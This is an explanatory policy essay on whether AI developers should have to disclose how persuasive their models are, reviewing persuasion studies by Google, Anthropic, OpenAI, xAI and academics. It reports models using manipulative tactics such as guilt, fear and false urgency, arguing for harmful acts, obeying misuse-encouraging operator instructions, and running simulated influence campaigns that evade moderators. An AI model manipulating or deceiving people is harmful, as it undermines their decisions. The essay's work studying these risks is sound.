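# Should AI developers have to disclose how persuasive their models are?

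## What is the disclosure question?

The disclosure question is whether the law should require AI developers, the companies that train AI models, to report what they have measured about how persuasive their models are. AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write and converse from vast amounts of text. People use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some developers run experiments on how much a conversation with a model persuades people. They choose which experiments to run and, for the most part, what to publish.

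Imagine that a developer, before releasing a new chatbot, asks 1,500 adults to choose between two pension funds, one cheap and one with high fees. A third of them first read a leaflet that favours the expensive fund. Another third discuss the choice with the company's current model, and the rest with the new one. The developer instructs both models to promote the expensive fund. In the leaflet group, 20% choose that fund, compared with 30% of those who used the current model and 42% of those who used the new one. The developer releases the new model anyway. It leaves the study out of the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. A bank then builds the model into its advice service. The bank, its customers and the financial regulator don't know the study exists.

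The case is invented, but developers do make this kind of comparison. Google compared its new model with the previous one and published the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It found no statistically significant difference in how much the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour, although the new model tried manipulative tactics more often. In the same year, OpenAI decided to stop evaluating its models specifically for their persuasive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

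### Persuasion and manipulation

The pension study measures how many people the model persuaded, but not how. Most people would care whether the model used accurate figures or a made-up deadline.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "persuasion" to mean influence on belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion by threats. The term covers rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It also covers manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, but a guilt trip can manipulate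 someone without planting any false belief.

Some writers use "persuasion" only for legitimate influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. A broader sense is more convenient here because most experiments count every change of mind, whatever caused it. "Manipulation" then means influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.

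In the pension case, a model persuades rationally if it truthfully describes the expensive fund's past returns, but manipulates if it invents a midnight deadline. Real conversations tend to mix the two, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

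They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which fails to respect a person's capacity to decide, even when it doesn't work. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action, and honest arguments can cause it too. For example, someone may accept a good argument for cooking a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. This makes it hard to decide what a disclosure law should cover. A law that covers only manipulation misses the harm caused by honest arguments, while one that covers all persuasion also applies to a model that is good at talking smokers into quitting.

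### Ability, habit and use

Persuasive capability is how much a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour when someone directs it to. Experimenters estimate it by measuring efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they interact with the model, relative to a comparison group. Propensity is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

Counting tactics in transcripts to measure propensity costs a developer far less than recruiting thousands of people to measure efficacy, but the two do not reliably rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the part of the study on public policy, they looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. When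 instructed to use such tactics, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies. When it had only a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate, it did so in 8.8%. Yet people who met the more manipulative version changed their minds about policy no more often than the others, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. If a developer published only its propensity figures, outsiders could not reliably infer efficacy from them.

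A model's ability to persuade is separate from how much anyone uses it to persuade. A model may be able to persuade people who have agreed to talk to it for ten minutes, while nobody with a cause to promote can get people to start the conversation. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts strong results in studies with an absence of visible effects in the world. A disclosure law based on laboratory tests would give people information about capability, but not about how much anyone uses it.

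### How a persuasion experiment works

The public-policy study by Akbulut and colleagues is a fair model of the type. Participants first mark their view of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then decides what they do next. Some chat with a model for at least five exchanges, while the model follows hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others turn over cards with written arguments for one side. Everyone marks their view again. Then they get the chance to act on it, by signing a petition or by giving up part of their payment as a donation. (The organisation that receives the donation is fictitious, and the researchers explain this afterwards.)

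The researchers include a comparison group because people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice, and because almost anyone who spends ten minutes on a subject may change their view a little. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute the final difference between them to the model.

A model's measured persuasiveness depends a good deal on what the comparison group does. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, that group read cards that already argued for a side, so the study measured what the model added to printed arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so they measured the effect of the whole persuasive conversation. The same model would probably look less persuasive by the first measure.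 Akbulut and colleagues had a similar problem within their own data. Their model did worst on health, but the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing on their own.

Researchers report effects in two main ways. Hackenburg and colleagues use percentage points. Suppose two groups start with an average agreement of 50 out of 100. If the group that talked to the persuasive model ends at 61 and the comparison group ends at 52, the effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. Everyone could have moved nine points, or a tenth of the group could have moved ninety, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

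For yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, Google and Akbulut and colleagues use odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who did the thing divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For the invented pension study, with 500 people in each group, the sums look like this:

| Group | Chose the expensive fund | Chose the cheap fund | Odds | Odds ratio against the leaflet |
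| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaflet | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Current model | 150 | 350 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| New model | 210 | 290 | 0.72 | 2.9 |

The share of people who chose the expensive fund roughly doubled, from 20% after the leaflet to 42% after the new model, a rise of 22 percentage points. Reporting this as an odds ratio of 2.9 makes it sound as if the share nearly tripled. If only 1 person in 100 had chosen the fund after the leaflet, the same odds ratio would have meant about 3 in 100 after the new model. Readers need the comparison group's figure as well as the ratio to tell these situations apart.

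Null results need similar care. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro, which had 610 participants, found "no statistically significant difference" from the previous model. The two models may still differ, because the result means only that a study of that size could not distinguish the gap from chance.

### Who is missing the information

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows something important that the other does not. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of what users know about AI systems' capabilities in general, links such gaps to misplaced trust and poor decisions about what to delegate to AI.

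Users are the most obvious group that does not know how persuasive a model is. They see one conversation, have nothing to compare it with, and often do not notice that the model is trying to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots promoted sponsored e-books to shoppers, and fewer than one in four shoppers noticed any steering.

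Deployers, the businesses and organisations that build a model into their own products, have only some of the relevant information. The bank in the pension case knows what it told the model to do, but not that the upgrade it installed last month sells expensive funds better than the old version did. It might need to know this, at least to comply with its own regulator's rules.

Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "information deficit" between industry and government. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, government and the public need mandatory, standardised reporting to get timely and accurate information.

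Independent researchers can run experiments on released models, but Salvi and colleagues point out that commercial systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Independent research also tends to lag behind the latest models. Linch (2026) reviewed the evidence for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and found it surprisingly difficult to establish how persuasive AI systems were at the time, or even three months earlier.

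Some of the people affected never use the model, such as the husband of the woman who moved her pension, or the family of a patient whom a chatbot talked out of treatment. They have no dealings with the developer and won't see a label on a chat window, so only a user or a regulator who has the information can use it to protect them.

### What a duty could cover, and who would receive it

"Disclose how persuasive the model is" could mean any of four things:

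- That the developer ran a test. In the pension case, outsiders would learn that a study of fund choices exists, and could ask for it.
- The result: 42 people in 100 after the new model, against 30 after the current one and 20 after the leaflet.
- The method, which includes who took part, what instructions the models had and what the comparison group read. Nobody can interpret the 42 without it.
- The threshold that the developer applied. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says extra safeguards are needed.

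A model reaches Google's threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A developer can truthfully announce that its model is below the threshold, but outsiders learn little from this if they don't know how high the threshold is. The new model in the pension case might also be below such a threshold.

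The information could go to a regulator in confidence, to deployers under contract, or to the public. A regulator with technical staff can use the full method, while a bank's compliance officer probably wants the result and a sentence on what it implies for selling financial products. Kolt and colleagues propose that government, other developers and independent experts receive evidence that a model can manipulate, but that only government receive details of how the developer trained it. It is consistent to favour a confidential report to a regulator and oppose a public score.

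All of these differ from telling users that they are talking to an AI, which Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. A user can know that a system is an AI without knowing how persuasive it is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone realised they were talking to an AI even without the label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

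That last notice disclosed the intent behind one campaign, which the deployer usually knows. The developer has a measurement of how persuasive the model itself is. The experiment didn't test disclosing that measurement, so it is no evidence that people would resist a chatbot any better after reading its persuasion score.

### The argument for a duty

The case for a legal duty to disclose persuasion tests rests on four premises:

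1. The developer knows how far its model can move people.
2. Others cannot cheaply find this out for themselves.
3. The knowledge bears on harm.
4. Telling them would help to reduce the harm.

The sections that follow test each premise, and all of them are open to doubt. The premise that developers know how persuasive their models are fails for any company that does not run the tests, and such a company would have no results to disclose unless the law also required testing. The premise that others cannot cheaply find out depends on how much it costs to repeat a developer's experiment on a public model, and on whether that model is the same one the developer tested. The premise about harm is in doubt because results from experiments may not carry over to real life. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen so far in real life than to the experiments.

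The fourth premise may be the weakest. Information helps only if the people who receive it put it to good use. A figure that helps a regulator ask good questions might also lead a user to ignore a chatbot's sound advice, or a fraudster to choose the most persuasive model on the market. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that somebody should have the information. Supporters of a disclosure law also need to show that developers would not volunteer the results, and that compelling them would not do more harm than good, for instance by making them test less.

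## What do developers measure and publish?

The case for a disclosure law assumes that developers know how persuasive their models are. Google fits this assumption best, because its researchers have tested models on thousands of people and published much of what they found. Anthropic tests whether its models can run a propaganda campaign, but it does so on a simulated social network. xAI has its model play a word game against another AI. OpenAI tested persuasion partly on people and graded its major models on it until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its safety framework.

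### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes its rules for handling severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs. Many models can already do that in experiments, but Google's threshold also requires a prospect of severe harm. Google DeepMind kept the threshold in the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but still calls it "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

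Google sets an alert threshold a little below each threshold of this kind. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the higher one before the next round of tests, so staff analyse the risk and draw up a response. If they decide the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the higher threshold, the response may include changing the alert threshold. The change could be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell that it has happened because they never knew the original number.

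The April version also added a lower tier, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google defined such tiers for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A model that talked thousands of customers into bad pension funds might therefore stay below every level that Google tracks.

Under the framework, Google "aims to share" relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a critical threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help to make AI safer. The information may include the design and results of the tests. In the invented pension case, a regulator would get nothing under this commitment, because the model never reached the threshold. The regulator also wouldn't be told about a model that did reach the threshold if Google believed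 its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

### The Gemini 3 Pro study

Google's fullest account of a persuasion test on a particular release is its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a given position. Google also gave the model manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured changes in people's views, petition signatures and donations.

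Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and stated that the results "did not near alert thresholds". The text gives no number for the alert threshold, so readers cannot check how close the results came.

They also can't tell how much weight to give the comparison between the models. It is unclear from the report whether the two models shared the 421 people or had 421 each. If the people were split equally and about half of one group changed their minds, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap were at least about 14 percentage points. With 421 people for each model, that figure would be about 10 points. Google's study could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one in the pension example, where the new model beat the old one by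 12 points.

In tests that relied partly on AI-simulated users, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often, even when nobody had told it to persuade. This mattered little in deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, which Google judges mainly by how effective the manipulation is. The company promised to keep monitoring the behaviour.

Outside testers, whom Google did not name, sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This result is reassuring about what the model will write for a malicious user, but the test didn't measure whether anyone would believe what it wrote.

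Google published much less about the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, covers manipulation in one table entry. The highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with people who had no AI, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The card omits the number of participants and the figures for each outcome, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed that report as its only full safety report.

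The 3.6 does reveal something about the alert threshold. If Google expresses the threshold as an odds ratio, it must be higher than 3.6.

### What Google's larger studies add

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published nine further studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. The public-policy studies used petitions and donations, as the release test had, and the other two subjects were new.

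In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. They then talked to a model or read cards that favoured one of the funds. Afterwards they could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, people chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

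The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or already leaning the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the middle. The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to the version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics.

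| Subject | Belief grew stronger: cards / model | Belief flipped: cards / model | Committed money: cards / model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 17% / 49% | 35% / 65% | 52% / 62% |
| Public policy | 47% / 56% | 31% / 49% | 12% / 15% |
| Health | 58% / 59% | 46% / 55% | 10% / 11% |

The largest effect was on people who already leaned towards the fund that the model was promoting. The share whose belief grew stronger went from 17% to 49%, an odds ratio of 4.8. This is well above the maximum of 3.6 that Google reported from its release tests. Outsiders can't tell whether 4.8 would have crossed the alert threshold, because they don't know what the threshold is or whether Google would apply it to an investment task. The release test of Gemini 3 Pro did not include one.

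Much of the difference between the subjects in the first column comes from the cards, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in the case of health. The groups that talked to the model ended up fairly close together, at 49%, 56% and 59%, while the groups that read cards ranged from 17% to 58%. The column therefore doesn't show that the model is nearly five times as persuasive about money as about health. The second column is better evidence that the model was particularly effective in finance, because more people flipped there than in the other two subjects.

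Changes in behaviour were smaller. Finance was the only area where the model caused a statistically significant increase in the share of people who put up money, a rise of 10 percentage points. A model would look more dangerous if its developer published only the largest odds ratio than if it published only the results for donations.

The finding that a more manipulative model is no more persuasive held for public policy, but the extra studies also complicate it. In finance, 49% of those who already leaned toward the model's position became more convinced when the model was told to manipulate, against 42% when it had only a hidden goal. In health, the manipulative version flipped 55% of opponents and the other version 41%, fewer than the cards did. The tactics may not explain these gaps, because the version with only a hidden goal was also told not to deceive people or invent facts. The researchers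 didn't count tactics in the finance and health conversations because they had checked their counting method only on policy.

That method also has problems. An AI judge reads each reply and decides whether it contains a manipulative tactic. The judge agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set full of difficult ones. The manipulation rate also depends heavily on whether the model is talking to real or simulated people. When the model was told to manipulate, the rate was 65% with AI-simulated people and 30% with real ones. If a law required developers to disclose "the manipulation rate" without specifying the method, nobody could compare the figures.

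Results varied by country too. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. For the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Google tested the model only on people in Britain.

Google has been unusually open about the method. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), King announced that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies. The nine studies covered only text conversations between one person and one model. Google plans to study sound, images, video and AI agents next, and is working out how to test persuasion ethically on deeply held personal beliefs.

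### Anthropic

In a 2024 study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, 3,832 people rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it by a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, were about as persuasive as the human ones.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards instead report on whether a model can run an influence campaign, an organised attempt to sway the public by deception. The company introduced this test with Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model gets the tools of an imitation social media platform, where moderators and opponents obstruct it. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training, to find out the most the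 model could do.

The test measures whether a model can run a campaign, which Google's experiments don't measure. A campaign needs accounts, targets, a schedule and a way to evade moderators. A model that handles all this could be dangerous even if each message were only as persuasive as a human's. But the test's targets aren't people, so it can't show how many minds such a campaign would change.

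Anthropic's framework for complying with California's law on large AI developers sets two thresholds for this ability. At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the groundwork for a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. At Tier 2, it can run the whole operation, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit people's trust, and manipulate their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

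Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model, released as Fable for general use with extra safeguards and as Mythos for selected partners. The helpful-only version scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic did not believe that the model had "conclusively surpassed" the threshold. Its reasons were that the model had reached the top of what the test could measure and that nobody had established how well the model worked on real people.

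Both are good reasons to doubt that the model is at Tier 2, but not to think that it is below it. Until a developer can settle the question, it has to decide whether to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. Anthropic did so for cyberattacks, where it judged that the same model was getting close to Tier 2 and deployed safeguards as if it had reached it. Google writes in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly.

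Testing on people would help only up to a point. An experimenter can hide a chatbot's aim for ten minutes and explain it afterwards, as Google does. Long-term manipulation of people who don't know about it is much harder to study ethically, and Anthropic includes it in its definition of Tier 2. The company may therefore have set a threshold that it can't easily show a model has crossed.

Anthropic also publishes how often its released models respond safely to requests that involve influence operations. The share of safe responses fell from 79% for Fable 5 to 65% for Fable 5.1. This matters because most people who want to run an influence campaign will have the released model, not the helpful-only one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes new filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or build rival ones, but none for manipulation.

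Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for harmful manipulation and other risks. Anthropic used their results in its overall risk assessment, but the card has no separate section on what they found about manipulation. Anthropic has also continued its own testing, running evaluations of influence operations on Claude Opus 5.

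### OpenAI

OpenAI was early to grade persuasion as a risk. From December 2023, its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's document, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each graded low, medium, high or critical. A medium model's output was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a news article. A critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release a model that remained above medium after safeguards.

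OpenAI published measurements under this system. In 2024, it tested the voice version of GPT-4o in a survey of more than 3,800 Americans. Conversations with the AI shifted their political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human did. Later that year, OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 medium for persuasion. In one test, o1 replied to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human raters compared its replies with those of forum members and found o1's more persuasive roughly 80 to 90% of the time. But the raters judged how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether their own opinions had changed.

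Other tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, the model played a con artist trying to get money out of another AI. In MakeMeSay, it tried to trick another AI into saying a particular word.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It had narrowed the framework to severe harms, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It planned instead to address persuasion by banning political campaigning with its products, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations. It also said it would keep studying persuasion.

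Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Fortune that the judgement about severity ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. But an AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service.

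The dispute was mainly about whether persuasion belongs on a list of possible catastrophes. OpenAI may well be right that it doesn't, but a bank choosing a model for its advice service may want to know how well the model sells even if there is no risk of thousands of deaths. When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it also dropped its main public commitment to measure and grade this ability. Five months later, Google added manipulation to its own framework. The two companies made opposite choices on much the same evidence, and either was free to reverse its decision.

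### xAI, Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

MakeMeSay is still in use, although OpenAI has dropped its persuasion category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, uses it as the company's only test of harmful manipulation. The tested model has 15 turns to get another AI to say a codeword. It can't say the word itself, and it loses if the other AI guesses what the word is. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. The opponent was a version of xAI's small Grok 3 Mini model that doesn't reason before it answers.

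xAI points out that this is a particularly simple test of manipulation, and concludes from the poor score that the model poses no significant risk of this kind. The argument works only if the game needs the same skills as persuading people, and less of them. That is doubtful. Steering someone towards an arbitrary word is an odd thing to do in conversation, and a model could be bad at it but good at explaining why a pension fund is a bargain. The risk that xAI describes is of models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", but no humans took part. Nor does the card give the number of games, or a result for the mode in which several copies of the model work together.

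Another result in the same card may matter more to someone worried about a dishonest deployer. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model following instructions better. The scenarios covered misuse in general, so the figure doesn't show how often Grok would obey an instruction to manipulate a customer.

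Meta left persuasion out of its February 2025 safety framework, which set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models, tested a range of recent models on persuasion and manipulation for its July 2025 risk report. It placed most of them in the middle of three risk zones, for which it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.

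### The tests side by side

The table covers the four developers whose tests are described in most detail above. Only Google and OpenAI have rows that show a measured effect on people, and OpenAI's measurement is from 2024.

| Developer and model | Whom the model had to persuade | Main published result | What outsiders still lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro release test (2025) | 610 people in Britain, including those who read flashcards | More effective than flashcards on most measures; no significant difference from the previous model | The alert threshold as a number; how many people talked to each model |
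| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Not stated in the model card | Highest odds ratio 3.6, below the alert threshold | Sample size and results for each outcome |
| Google, research on Gemini 3 Pro (2026) | 10,101 people in three countries, including those who read cards | Odds ratios from 0.7 to 4.8, depending on subject, outcome and instructions | Whether any of these results would trigger an alert |
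| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Simulated targets on an imitation social network | Score in the Tier 2 range, classed as inconclusive | The effect on real people |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o voice (2024) | More than 3,800 Americans, surveyed on their opinions | AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones | A commitment to repeat the test on later models |
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | Human raters and other AI models | Graded medium; beat forum members' replies about 80 to 90% of the time | Whether readers changed their own minds |
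| xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | A small AI model | Won 8% of word games | Any test on people; the number of games |

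## Can outsiders find out for themselves?

Anyone can buy access to a released model, recruit volunteers and measure how much it changes their minds. Academics and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have reported such experiments on far more people than any developer has. These results weaken the premise that only developers know how persuasive their models are, at least for models already on sale.

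### Independent experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for one side of an issue in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers also looked for ways to make a model more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to rely on facts and evidence, which raised the average effect to 10.6 points, 27% more than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial learning from text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted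 was most likely to change minds. This method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy may have fallen because a model making so many claims runs out of reliable facts. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people, because an open model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

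Outsiders can also rank competing models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the ranking depends partly on the instructions the models are given, which a single score for each model would not show. Telling models to rely on facts made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

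Other experiments compare AI with skilled people. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed with lay people, debaters from the world championships and professional canvassers. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points, 6 more than the debaters. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, the gap shrank to about 4 points. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half.

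In that study's last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p, more than three times as much. Linch objects that we may not learn much about real donations from such small sums.

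The British institute supported this work and now runs large trials of its own. By late 2025, almost 100,000 people had taken part in its trials on deception, persuasion and relationships with AI, according to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025). Gausen argues that automated tests can't replace these trials. Such tests can detect a persuasive argument in a reply, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already think.

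Automated tests are more useful for finding out what a model is willing to argue. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether recent models would argue for plainly harmful acts, such as mass murder and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro tried nearly every time, compared with 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the prompt no longer mentioned research, and to about 25% when the researchers set the model to reason at length.

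This would surprise a reader of Google's own report, because Google's outside testers had found few overtly harmful responses. The difference may be due to the kind of request. Kowal and colleagues observe that models which refuse to help with a crime will often agree to persuade someone else to commit it. They counted attempts and did not measure whether the arguments work. Nobody can ethically test that on people, so developers are no better placed than outsiders to find out.

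Kowal and colleagues also re-examined Google's chart comparing Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor. On one measure of belief change, the estimated odds had more than doubled, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the new model is probably more persuasive, which is reasonable, but the data are too imprecise to confirm it. Outsiders could make this argument only because Google had published the chart.

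### Why nobody can read persuasiveness off a specification

The 2025 experiments suggest that a model's size, age or general ability doesn't reveal how persuasive it is, so outsiders need experiments like these to find out. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them added about 1.8 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own undisclosed ways, the link largely vanished, with an estimated gain of 0.3 points per tenfold increase and a plausible range from −1.2 to 1.9.

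GPT-4o shows how much post-training can matter. The researchers compared the August 2024 version with one from March 2025, which they believed to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Across all the models in the study, ten times as much computation predicted a gain of 1.59 points. At that rate, gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times the computation (3.5 ÷ 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases). Someone who knew only the name and size of the two versions would have predicted no difference.

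Scores on other tests are an unreliable guide to persuasiveness too. Grok 4 came last in Chen and colleagues' ranking, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues do think that general progress is making models more persuasive. Even if that is true on average, a bank can't use it to work out which of two new models is better at selling pension funds.

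Somebody has to run an experiment to measure how persuasive a model is, but it needn't be the developer. Hackenburg and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, measured the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI knew what it had changed in post-training, but it would have needed a similar test to learn how the change affected persuasiveness.

Because post-training matters so much, results go out of date quickly, even when a model keeps its name. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini Pro's willingness to argue for harmful acts rose and fell sharply from one release to the next. Some versions from the previous year were no longer available, so outsiders who had not already tested them could not do so.

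### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In most experiments on released models, researchers pay people to have a particular conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people talk about whatever they liked. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

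Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, and was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

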